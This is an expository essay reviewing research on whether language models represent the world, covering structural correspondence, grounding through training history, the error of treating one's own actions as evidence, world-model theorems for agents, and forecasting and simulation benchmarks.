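Researchers have decoded maps and timelines from language models that seem to answer the octopus argument. Williams (2025) examines whether they do in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states match relations among the external things they are paired with. For example, the names of neighbouring cities might produce similar patterns of activation.

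Williams argues that correspondences between a system's internal activity and the world are too easy to come by to count as representation by themselves. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's neurons might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams holds that a system must also exploit the correspondence.

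One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that the system's later processing must respond to the internal relations in question. Slight differences in colour between neurons might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

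The other condition is success relevance, which means that the system must do better at its tasks the more closely its internal structure matches the external one. Williams's model case is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places have strong connections, and according to some theories, the rat uses those connections to plan its routes. If the connections didn't match the layout of its surroundings, the rat would choose bad routes.

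This condition is much harder to establish for a language model. Its activations may match patterns in word use, which in turn match the world. The model may rely only on the match with word use, in which case the match with the world would be a side effect. The circle of months, which word counts alone can produce, is a plausible example.

### If Poland moved its capital

A model's task helps determine whether its success depends on the world. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it goes on answering "Warsaw" too. This is now the wrong answer to a geography question, but it is still a correct prediction of the next token.

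Williams decides which standard applies by looking at the model's training history, a method he takes from biology. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and they kept this habit because those things were usually nutritious. A frog therefore succeeds when it catches food and fails if it gets a black pellet instead. For a language model, the equivalent question is why training preserved its tendency to give certain answers.

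Pretraining reinforces an output for matching the token that actually came next, so a model that completes the sentence about goldfish with "three seconds" has done its task properly. According to Williams, training on human feedback is different because people rate answers partly for honesty, and the training discourages false answers because they are false. The same answer, "Warsaw", could therefore be a success for a pretrained model and a failure for a chatbot built from it.

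A pretrained model may represent the world as well as text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's actual capital and then adjust its prediction to allow for the writer's mistakes. It would then be representing the world as a step towards predicting the writer. Or it might skip that step and use only the links between words such as "Poland" and "Warsaw". The training objective is compatible with both.

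### An experiment to separate the two

Williams proposes testing whether representations are about the world or only about text by using cases where facts and word associations differ. He suggests that Australia may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher would choose a layer and adjust the pattern of its activations, once to better match the real relations between countries and capitals, and once to better match the word statistics. She would then compare how much each adjustment improved the model's performance. She could also weaken each match and compare the harm.

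For a pretrained model, the measure of performance would be how much probability it gives to the words people write, and for a chatbot trained on feedback, how often its answers are true. If bringing the activations closer to the real capitals improved a pretrained model's performance more, this would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of the real capitals even though its task is to predict text.

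Williams considers Chen and colleagues' attempt to edit the locations of cities in a model's activations a step in this direction, but one that falls short in two ways. Chen and colleagues scored their models on correct answers instead of probable ones, although the models had only been pretrained. They also moved the activations only towards or away from the real coordinates, never towards word statistics. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of a truth direction with a direction for probable text is closer to Williams's experiment in one respect. But that experiment needs statements that are true but improbable, or false but probable, and in Marks and Tegmark's statements truth and probability almost coincided.

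The proposed experiment has a weakness when applied to chatbots. Later layers might read the answer off the edited layer, in which case moving the activations for Australia towards Canberra would produce more true answers whatever the layer had represented before. The result is informative only if the later layers have adapted to one structure and perform worse when given the other. A pretrained model seems a better subject because its score depends on what people write, so it would be harder to explain the result if the real capitals gave the better score.

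### Does human feedback connect a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also give training history a central role. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", including links between words and sensory data, links between words and other words, and links to a database of facts. In their view, these links connect representations to each other but don't explain how any of them connects to the world. Only what they call referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The final version (2026) sets two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about a thing in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

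They think language models can meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on what others have said or written. A language model adds another link to this chain of testimony. Williams is less sure, because people often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, which makes the occurrence of a word a poor sign that the thing it names is present.

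For the second condition, they appeal mainly to training on human feedback, which rewards factual accuracy. They argue more tentatively that pretraining may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves.

In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot then carries out. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's body connects the language model to the world, because nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Their reason is very close to Sutton's claim (b), that nothing checks a language model's predictions against what follows an action. On the Brains Blog, they contrast systems like SayCan with newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception, action and success.

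They also imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Developers collect such recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model, including what tends to follow from people's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it would still have no direct contact with the things in the recordings. Sutton would presumably object for a similar reason, since the network would learn from other people's actions and never take any of its own.

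Coelho Mollo and Millière would disagree with Sutton about the chatbot, because they think feedback on accuracy measures the model against the world, while Sutton says that people keep the model's knowledge correct, so it can't do so itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the related objection that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. Williams's own example of the frog supports this objection. If the frog's habit is about food because nutritious prey sustained the habit, then a chatbot's habit should be about whatever sustained it, and the immediate cause was raters judging its answers true. Raters who believed the myth about goldfish would reward "three seconds" and penalise the correct answer.

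However, a rater's judgement can depend on the facts. If a rater looks up Poland's capital before scoring the answer, a change of capital would eventually change the reward. How far human feedback connects a model to the world therefore depends on what the raters check. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in part that a system can have the function of being accurate and still often be wrong, as when a prey animal repeatedly reacts to predators that aren't there. This explains occasional errors by raters, but not why the function should be truth rather than agreement with the raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

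### Identical models and similar structures

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that whether a model refers to the world shouldn't depend on whether it was trained on human feedback. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that this training changes none of its weights. The models before and after training are identical, yet on the view he attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière, only the second refers to anything in the world. Søgaard calls it absurd that, among copies of both models shared online, some would refer to things and others wouldn't, although nobody could tell them apart.

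It may be less absurd than it sounds. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one, and only its history makes it a forgery. If training history likewise helps to determine what a model's states are about, then probes and interventions on the frozen network can't settle the question alone. Researchers would also have to know how the developers trained the model.

Søgaard thinks a model can refer to things through its internal structure and through its links to the people who wrote and selected its training data. For the internal structure, he cites work in which researchers aligned the vector spaces of different languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any example translations. Language models' vector spaces also resemble those of networks trained on images. He denies that such matches are trivial, because researchers compare the spaces using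 a fixed measure of distance and can't redefine the relations to produce a match.

He also argues that models exploit these similarities. His evidence is that models whose structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases perform better on various tasks. This is weaker than the evidence Williams asks for, because a model whose activations match the world more closely will usually match word statistics more closely too, and either could explain the better performance.

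Søgaard claims to have shown only "weak" referential semantics, meaning a connection to another representation of the world, such as a set of images, and not to the world itself. The result counts against the view that language models learn only how words relate to one another. It is weaker evidence against claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about, since translations and captions also come from people. Even good translation may not require much knowledge of the world. Bender and Koller accepted that accurate translation learned without paired examples would seem to contradict their argument, but suggested that translating might not require understanding.

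Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* takes nearly the opposite position to Søgaard's. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, rather than directly representing the world. This resembles claim (a), except that developers help decide what counts as appropriate.

### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it connects things through facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it finds a principle that unifies many facts. A model may do all of this for some tasks and rely on memorised text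 or rules of thumb for others, so Beckmann and Queloz don't give a single verdict on whether models understand.

Their main example of the lowest level is a pattern that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The pattern reached its highest values only when the bridge was in the input. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

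Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that such a pattern might be a mere correlate, since any network that compresses its data efficiently will contain patterns that match the causes of the data. They reply that the bridge pattern meets criteria like Williams's because the model uses it to produce its output. The intervention demonstrates causal sensitivity, but it is less clear that it demonstrates success relevance. If San Francisco secretly painted the bridge grey, the pattern would still respond to "the orange bridge", and the model would still predict text about it correctly. So the experiment is evidence for a representation that unifies many ways of presenting the bridge, but it can't show whether the model's success depends on the bridge or on what people write about it.

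The second level matters most for claim (a) because it concerns how things stand in the world. The evidence considered so far suggests that models reach this level in some domains, such as board games, and only partly in others. Beckmann and Queloz's framework describes this uneven result more easily than a yes-or-no question about world models would. The framework does not address claims (b) and (c), because a model could grasp many connections without having a goal or ever learning from the results of an action.

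### World models that support action

Yildirim and Paul (2023) come closest to Sutton. In *From task structures to world models*, they grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which is the ability to perform tasks. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which involves using a model of the objects, places and causes that a statement is about. For example, a person can work out from how objects move that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

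GPT-4 answered that question correctly in all ten of Yildirim and Paul's trials. But when they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered incorrectly in eight out of ten. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, a method that works less well with rarer wording. The result is weak evidence about present models, which are far more capable, but the test is good because it changes the wording without changing the physical situation.

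They think that pretraining could in principle give a model knowledge of the world. A model has to compress its training text, and it could do so by recovering the processes that produced the text, which include physical events as well as writers' habits. But it could also compress the text in many other ways. They were not impressed by early evidence that language models represent how colours relate to one another. In one study, distances in the models' activations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with distances in human colour perception, even though colour space has just three dimensions and people write about colours a lot. They expected larger models to do better, and noted that coarse knowledge of the world is enough for most tasks.

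The 2024 journal version, which Williams quotes, adds a requirement that a world model should enable "accurate planning and high-reward actions back in the real world". This requires much more than being able to decode a map from a model's activations. A map of Poland, for example, would also have to help someone get to Warsaw.

Williams argues that being unable to travel doesn't disqualify a chatbot that produces only text, since its text can still be right or wrong about the world. If somebody follows its directions to Warsaw and arrives, that would be evidence that the model's representation of Poland can support successful action, which is close to what Sutton means by a world model. It still wouldn't refute claim (b), because the traveller, rather than the model, would have tested the directions. Unless the developers trained the model on the result, its weights would be the same whether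 or not she arrived.

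## How does representing the world differ from predicting the results of one's own actions?

A traveller following a language model's directions to Warsaw needs to know where she is and where each turn will take her. Most of the experiments described so far tested for the kind of knowledge a map supplies, whereas Sutton's transition model predicts what an action will do.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard definitions. An agent's history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. A state representation turns this history into an estimate of the present state, s. A transition model gives

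p(s′ | s, a),

the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. An agent also has a policy, π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of each action when the history is h and the task is g.

Suppose a small robot moves around a three-by-three grid of squares, and a network reads its position from a ceiling camera. With new tyres, the command "right" always moves the robot one square to the right unless a wall is in the way. With worn tyres, the wheels spin 30% of the time and the robot stays put. The camera's pictures look the same in both cases, so the network can represent the robot's position perfectly without containing any information about how well the tyres grip.

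A policy can also do well without either kind of knowledge. The rule "Go right until you bump into a wall, then go down until you bump into another" takes the robot from the top left corner to the bottom right as quickly as possible, whichever tyres it has. A robot with only a bump sensor could follow it.

In a board game, representing the state is harder to separate from predicting how a move will change it. An Othello move fully determines how the board changes, so a network that can compute the board from any list of moves can also compute the result of a possible move if someone adds it to the list. But adding "right" to the robot's history doesn't determine whether the tyres gripped.

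In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that every language model is already a world model of a limited kind. The state is the text so far, the only possible action is to add a token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This is formally correct, but Dubois accepts that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy for choosing tokens. If a model writes "turn left at the station", the next state in this sense is a slightly longer text, which doesn't include the traveller's new position.

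Even a system that has the relevant knowledge may not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b play a game on a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and stated whether the model had the key. Before the model began to reason, probes were right in every held-out case about whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes also placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. Yet in three failures the researchers describe, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. That report amounts to a prediction that the move would fail, so in these cases the model had the relevant part of a transition model and didn't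 use it.

Reasoning before each move made the model's actions more consistent with the position that the probes decoded, even though the position became harder to decode. The measure of consistency is rough because it relies on preferences inferred from the model's moves. Before the model reasoned, those preferences predicted new moves only 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Other people's actions

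A language model could learn about transitions from text, which is full of actions and their results. Zhu shows that a model that learns to predict a record of alternating actions and observations learns two things at once:

p(a, o′ | h) = π(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a)

The policy π(a | h) predicts what the person in the record did, and p(o′ | h, a) predicts the next observation, o′. But Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions. One reason is that somebody else chose the actions in the text, possibly for reasons the text leaves out.

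Suppose that two diseases, A and B, are equally common and cause the same symptoms. Doctors test every patient and then prescribe the matching drug, which cures 90% of patients. The wrong drug would cure 10%. The records list the symptoms, the drug and the outcome, but not the test. In these records, a cure follows drug A 90% of the time, and a language model trained on them will learn that figure. If the model then prescribes drug A to new patients without testing them, half of them will have disease B, and the cure rate will be

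0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The figure of 90% is correct for the doctors' patients. It is wrong for the model's patients because a doctor's choice of drug is evidence about the disease, whereas the model's choice is not. Conditioning on drug A means treating the prescription as something one has observed, which gives P(cure | drug A) = 0.9. Intervening means setting the prescription oneself, without regard to the disease, which gives P(cure | do(drug A)) = 0.5. (The word "intervening" has the same sense as in the experiments on activations, but here it is the patient's treatment that changes.)

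A probe could also mislead a researcher in this example. Everyone in the records who took drug A had disease A, so once the model has written "drug A", its activations may clearly represent disease A, which helps predict the rest of the record. A probe for the disease could be right every time on the doctors' records, but it would predict disease A with the same confidence when the model had chosen drug A itself, and would then be right half the time. The researcher would have found a clear representation of the disease that resulted from the model's own unsupported choice of drug.

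The mistake gets worse if the treatment fails. Someone who had picked drug A at random should now think that the patient probably has disease B, with a probability of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Drug B would cure 82% of such patients, and a second course of drug A only 18% (if each course works or fails independently). But the doctors never gave anyone the wrong drug, so every patient in the records whom drug A failed to cure still has disease A. A model that imitates the doctors will prescribe drug A again.

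### Treating one's own choices as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of mistake a self-delusion. Their simplest example has the same structure as the example of the two drugs. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model is trained on the choices of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

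They also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the model imitated knew which arm was best but chose it only 60% of the time. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs of 20 rounds it settled on a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at the start and settled on the best one in all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate this pattern, but it can be explained mathematically.

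In the drug example, a model that conditions on everything updates its belief about the disease in proportion to

P(disease) × P(drug | disease) × P(outcome | disease, drug)

The remedy is to leave out the middle term when the model chose the drug itself. With that term, prescribing drug A reduces the probability of disease B to zero, where it stays whatever the outcome, because no doctor in the records gave drug A for disease B. Without the term, the outcome is the only new evidence, and one failure of drug A raises the probability of disease B to 0.9.

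A language model doesn't calculate these terms separately, so nobody can delete just one. Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure instead. The model chooses a drug, and a doctor who has seen the test then reveals which drug she would have prescribed. One loss depends on the probability the model gave to the doctor's choice, but the case continues with the model's choice and its actual result. The model also predicts that result, and a second loss measures the error. This second loss checks the model's predictions against what follows its actions, a check that language models lack according to claim (b).

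The procedure needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available to comment on the model's choices. Old records can't replace her, because they don't show what she would have done with the same patient after the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of how to learn from records alone.

They apply the argument to chatbots, treating the user's words as observations and the model's own words as actions. A model that invents a detail early in an answer may continue as if a knowledgeable writer had supplied it. Training a later model on that answer reinforces the mistake.

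The problem doesn't arise when the test result appears in the text. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction, because the choice of drug adds no information about the disease beyond the test result. Ortega and colleagues also expect little harm when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. So the problem should be small when a document contains most of what its author knew, as a worked proof does, and larger when the author acted on something he saw but didn't write down.

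### Do language models make this mistake?

Two experiments suggest that language models can treat their own outputs as evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In most cases, they also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. It never changed its answer when it could see its first answer and received no advice.

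The model's first answer contained no new information about the city. But in ordinary text, people who give an answer usually have some reason for it, so a model that treats its own answer like a person's would become more confident, as Gemma did. The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that Gemma tends to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total by repeatedly looking up a number in a list and adding it. The researchers wrote false histories in which the model seemed to have made varying numbers of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth step, even though it was scored only on whether it had added the latest number correctly to the previous total. Larger models were no less affected.

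Sinha and colleagues think this happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. Karvonen's chess network similarly played badly after 20 random moves, because such moves usually come from weak players. In both cases, the earlier text serves as evidence about what kind of person is producing it. But "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes, so the effect is not inevitable in a system that began by predicting text.

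### Why varied goals require a transition model

The robot needs no knowledge of its tyres to follow its rule for reaching the corner, but that rule works for only one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the world. They use "world model" to mean a model of these changes, or transition model, and contrast it with representations of the present state, such as those found in Othello-GPT.

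Their proof gives a way to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot is in the middle square, and its owner wants to know how often "right" works there. She offers it two goals. One is to start with the command "up" and then have at most k of ten attempts to move right succeed. The other is to start with "down" and then have more than k succeed. The robot returns to the middle square before each attempt. It can't affect how well its tyres grip, so it should choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

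If "right" works 70% of the time, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, so for k = 6 the robot should start with "down". The probability of more than seven is 0.38, so for k = 7 it should start with "up". By trying different values of k, the owner can find where the choice switches and infer that "right" works roughly 70% of the time, without looking inside the robot or asking it for a prediction.

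Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a probability P estimated this way is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models.

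The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can eventually be reached from every other. The agent must see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same situation. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

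Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to achieve a result with its next action, we may be unable to infer any transition probability from its choices. For example, the action "right" may be the best way to move one square to the right whether it works 70% or 99% of the time, so we can't tell from the agent's choice which probability is correct.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. The extension holds only if the goals concern the actual state of the world. If they concern what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing anything about transitions between states. The distinction matters for a chatbot rewarded by its developers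 when users say they are satisfied. Getting a patient to report a cure is a goal about observations, and a model might achieve it without knowing which drug works.

### What the theorem implies for language-model agents

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train a language model to predict how computer environments respond, including command lines, websites and Android phones. The theorem shows that if a language-model agent reliably achieves many long and varied goals in some environment, its choices contain a model of what actions do there. This would count strongly against Sutton's statement that language models can't predict what will happen, at least for that environment. The theorem doesn't show that existing language models can make such predictions, and how well they do so has to be measured.

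The theorem's assumptions fit real computer work only loosely. An agent that deletes a file without a backup can't return to the earlier state, and websites change without warning. The experiment with imperfect agents suggests the conclusion may hold despite some violations of these assumptions, but it used a very small, artificial world.

The theorem also doesn't depend on how the agent learned, so it doesn't show whether claim (b) is true of the agent's training. It has little bearing on claim (c), that a language model has no goal, because it assumes somebody gives the agent its goals.

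The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues prove only that an outsider can recover the model from the agent's policy. They acknowledge that their method may miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly, and that a probe might find it. The grid player that walked into walls may be such an agent. Behaviour and activations therefore provide different evidence, and neither can fully replace the other.

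### Must a failed prediction change the predictor?

Sutton also requires that a failed prediction change the system that made it. In their interview, Patel replied that models do adjust within a context. A model working on a math problem may try one approach, identify it as wrong and start again.

Nothing outside the model has contradicted it here, so a better example for Patel's purpose is a programming agent that runs its code, gets an error message and tries something else. The agent's weights stay the same, but its next prediction changes because the history now includes the error. Sutton was therefore wrong if he meant that unexpected events have no effect on a language model.

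A system may not have to change its weights to make real predictions. A weather forecasting program uses new measurements every day to correct its estimate of the atmosphere while its equations stay the same, and its forecasts can still be right or wrong. Similarly, when drug A fails, a doctor who knows how often each drug cures each disease revises her belief about which disease the patient has, and doesn't need to revise those figures. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with memory can learn to adapt in this way while its weights stay fixed.

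A network can even improve its transition model by adjusting within a context. Zhu notes that past transitions help an agent identify how an unfamiliar environment works, even if the agent can see the present state perfectly. If the robot's wheels spin on three of its first ten moves, a network that has trained with many kinds of tyres could infer that the robot's tyres are worn.

Sutton's demand therefore seems too strong as a test of whether a system can predict, but more reasonable as a test of whether it can keep its predictions accurate. A network trained only with new and worn tyres may not respond well to a flat one. A model can also adjust in the wrong way. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, compared with advice that agreed. The model that treats its prescription as evidence adjusts after drug A fails,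 but still infers that the patient has disease A.

The drug example also shows a limit of adjustment within a context. The model gives drug A a 10% chance of failing, so one failure is only weak evidence that this estimate is wrong. It would take a long series of patients to show that the drug is failing half the time. If each patient has a separate conversation, the model never has that series in its context. After a thousand patients, about 500 of whom recovered, it will still give the drug a 90% chance of working for the next one, unless somebody adds the earlier results to its context or uses them to train it.

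## Can present language models predict what will happen and what their actions will cause?

The prescribing model in the drug example would do badly in a forecasting contest. Such contests test Sutton's unqualified claim to Patel that language models can't predict what will happen.

### Forecasting contests

A typical forecasting question is how many cars a company will deliver next quarter. Forecasters give probabilities, which the organisers later score against the outcome. A model cannot have read the answer, because nobody knows it yet.

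Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer 2026 lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), since two equally good teams would differ by at least this much more than 93% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points is like giving 73% to an outcome the bots gave 60%, while a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 60.2%. The best people are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

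In September 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Bots held three of the top five places on 20 August, according to standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, and has also been working with an AI forecasting company.

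Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares bots with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The organisers announced the result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It objects, among other things, that an AI system that follows prediction markets will move when the market moves, even if the traders are overreacting to the news. A bot that copied market prices could forecast well while modelling only what traders believe, which would fit claim (a), that a language model models speakers and not the world they speak about. To rule out this explanation, bots would have to beat the prices they can see or do well on questions that have no market.

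Similarly, a bot that matches the professionals might be predicting what a professional would say. To do that without seeing the professional's conclusion, it would have to infer the conclusion from the latest news, which is most of what forecasting involves.

Sutton's statement is therefore false if he meant that systems built on language models can't predict events. Most of the winning bots are specialised systems that add forecasting tools to a language model, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind them. The contests measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether a bot represents the economy it is forecasting or reaches its answer in some other way.

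The contests also don't test whether a bot can predict how its actions affect the next state. They test only whether it can predict the next state itself, because the car company will deliver the same number of cars whatever the bot predicts.

### Forecasts about choices

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the opposition won the next election, come closer to this. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that present systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

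Even a correct conditional forecast can be a poor guide to action, for the same reason that the doctors' records misled the model in the drug example. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad now. The opposition wins 80% of elections held in a bad economy and 40% of those held in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad next year, and a good one has a 20% chance. The probability of a bad economy next year is then

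(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53

if the opposition wins, and about 0.33 if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition damages the economy, although in this example the winner has no effect on it.

The solution is to make separate forecasts for a good and a bad present economy, which removes the difference between the parties. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but would take a machine only a moderate amount of computation. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method would still fail if an important variable were missing, like the test result that the doctors saw but that wasn't in the records.

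The institute's researchers test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because no one can observe what would have happened in the real world if the other party had won an election. In the game, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can repeat this many times and compare a system's forecasts with the results.

### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to give a language model a state and an action and have it predict the next state. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, using 31 text games about everyday tasks. They gave GPT-4 a list of the game's objects and their properties, together with an action, and had it write out the new list. They distinguished the direct effect of an action from the changes that follow in the environment. For instance, turning on a tap makes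 the tap's state "on", and then the cup beneath it fills with water. When something changed, GPT-4 predicted the direct effects correctly in at most 77.1% of cases and the environment's own changes in at most 49.7%.

It got the complete new state right in at most 59.9% of these cases. At that accuracy, a ten-step simulation would be right at every step only about 0.6% of the time (0.599¹⁰), assuming that each step has the same chance of being right and that errors are never corrected. Even with 99% accuracy per step, a 50-step simulation would be free of errors only 61% of the time. An agent that observes the real environment after every action can correct its record of the current state, so these errors matter mainly when it has to plan several moves ahead.

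Early results for websites and software were also mixed. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked language models which of two web pages would follow an action. The models were right about 55% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing, while people were right 83% of the time. In *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could work out what short Python functions would return. GPT-4 was right 81% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Running one of these functions is an action whose result depends only on the code and input in the prompt, whereas a web page can depend on a database the model has never seen.

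All of these models are now old. *From Word to World* (2025) reports more encouraging results for models trained specifically to predict what happens in text-based environments. With enough suitable training, the models kept track of a consistent state over long sequences of actions. They also helped agents, for example by letting them check an action before carrying it out. But the models' reliability depended heavily on the environment's complexity and on whether the training data covered the kinds of behaviour they later had to simulate.

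A simulator trained on records of cautious players could therefore predict the effects of opening a door accurately but be useless for predicting the effects of setting fire to it. An agent trying to improve on its predecessors will take actions that nobody in the records took, and the simulator is least reliable for those actions.

The models in these results had additional training on records of actions and their effects, which Zhu also recommends over relying on ordinary text. The results show that a language model can learn a transition model, but they provide little evidence of how much of one it has after pretraining alone. The evidence for a consistent state also comes from the models' predictions, not their activations.

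An agent that has a simulator may not use it well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a paper by Qian and colleagues titled *Current agents fail to leverage world model as tool for foresight*.

### Games without instructions

The web pages and text games in these tests resemble things that people have often described. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come with no instructions, but people can solve all of them. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions. The player has to discover what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win.

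The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The best frontier model scored 0.51% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100% on the same two set-ups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

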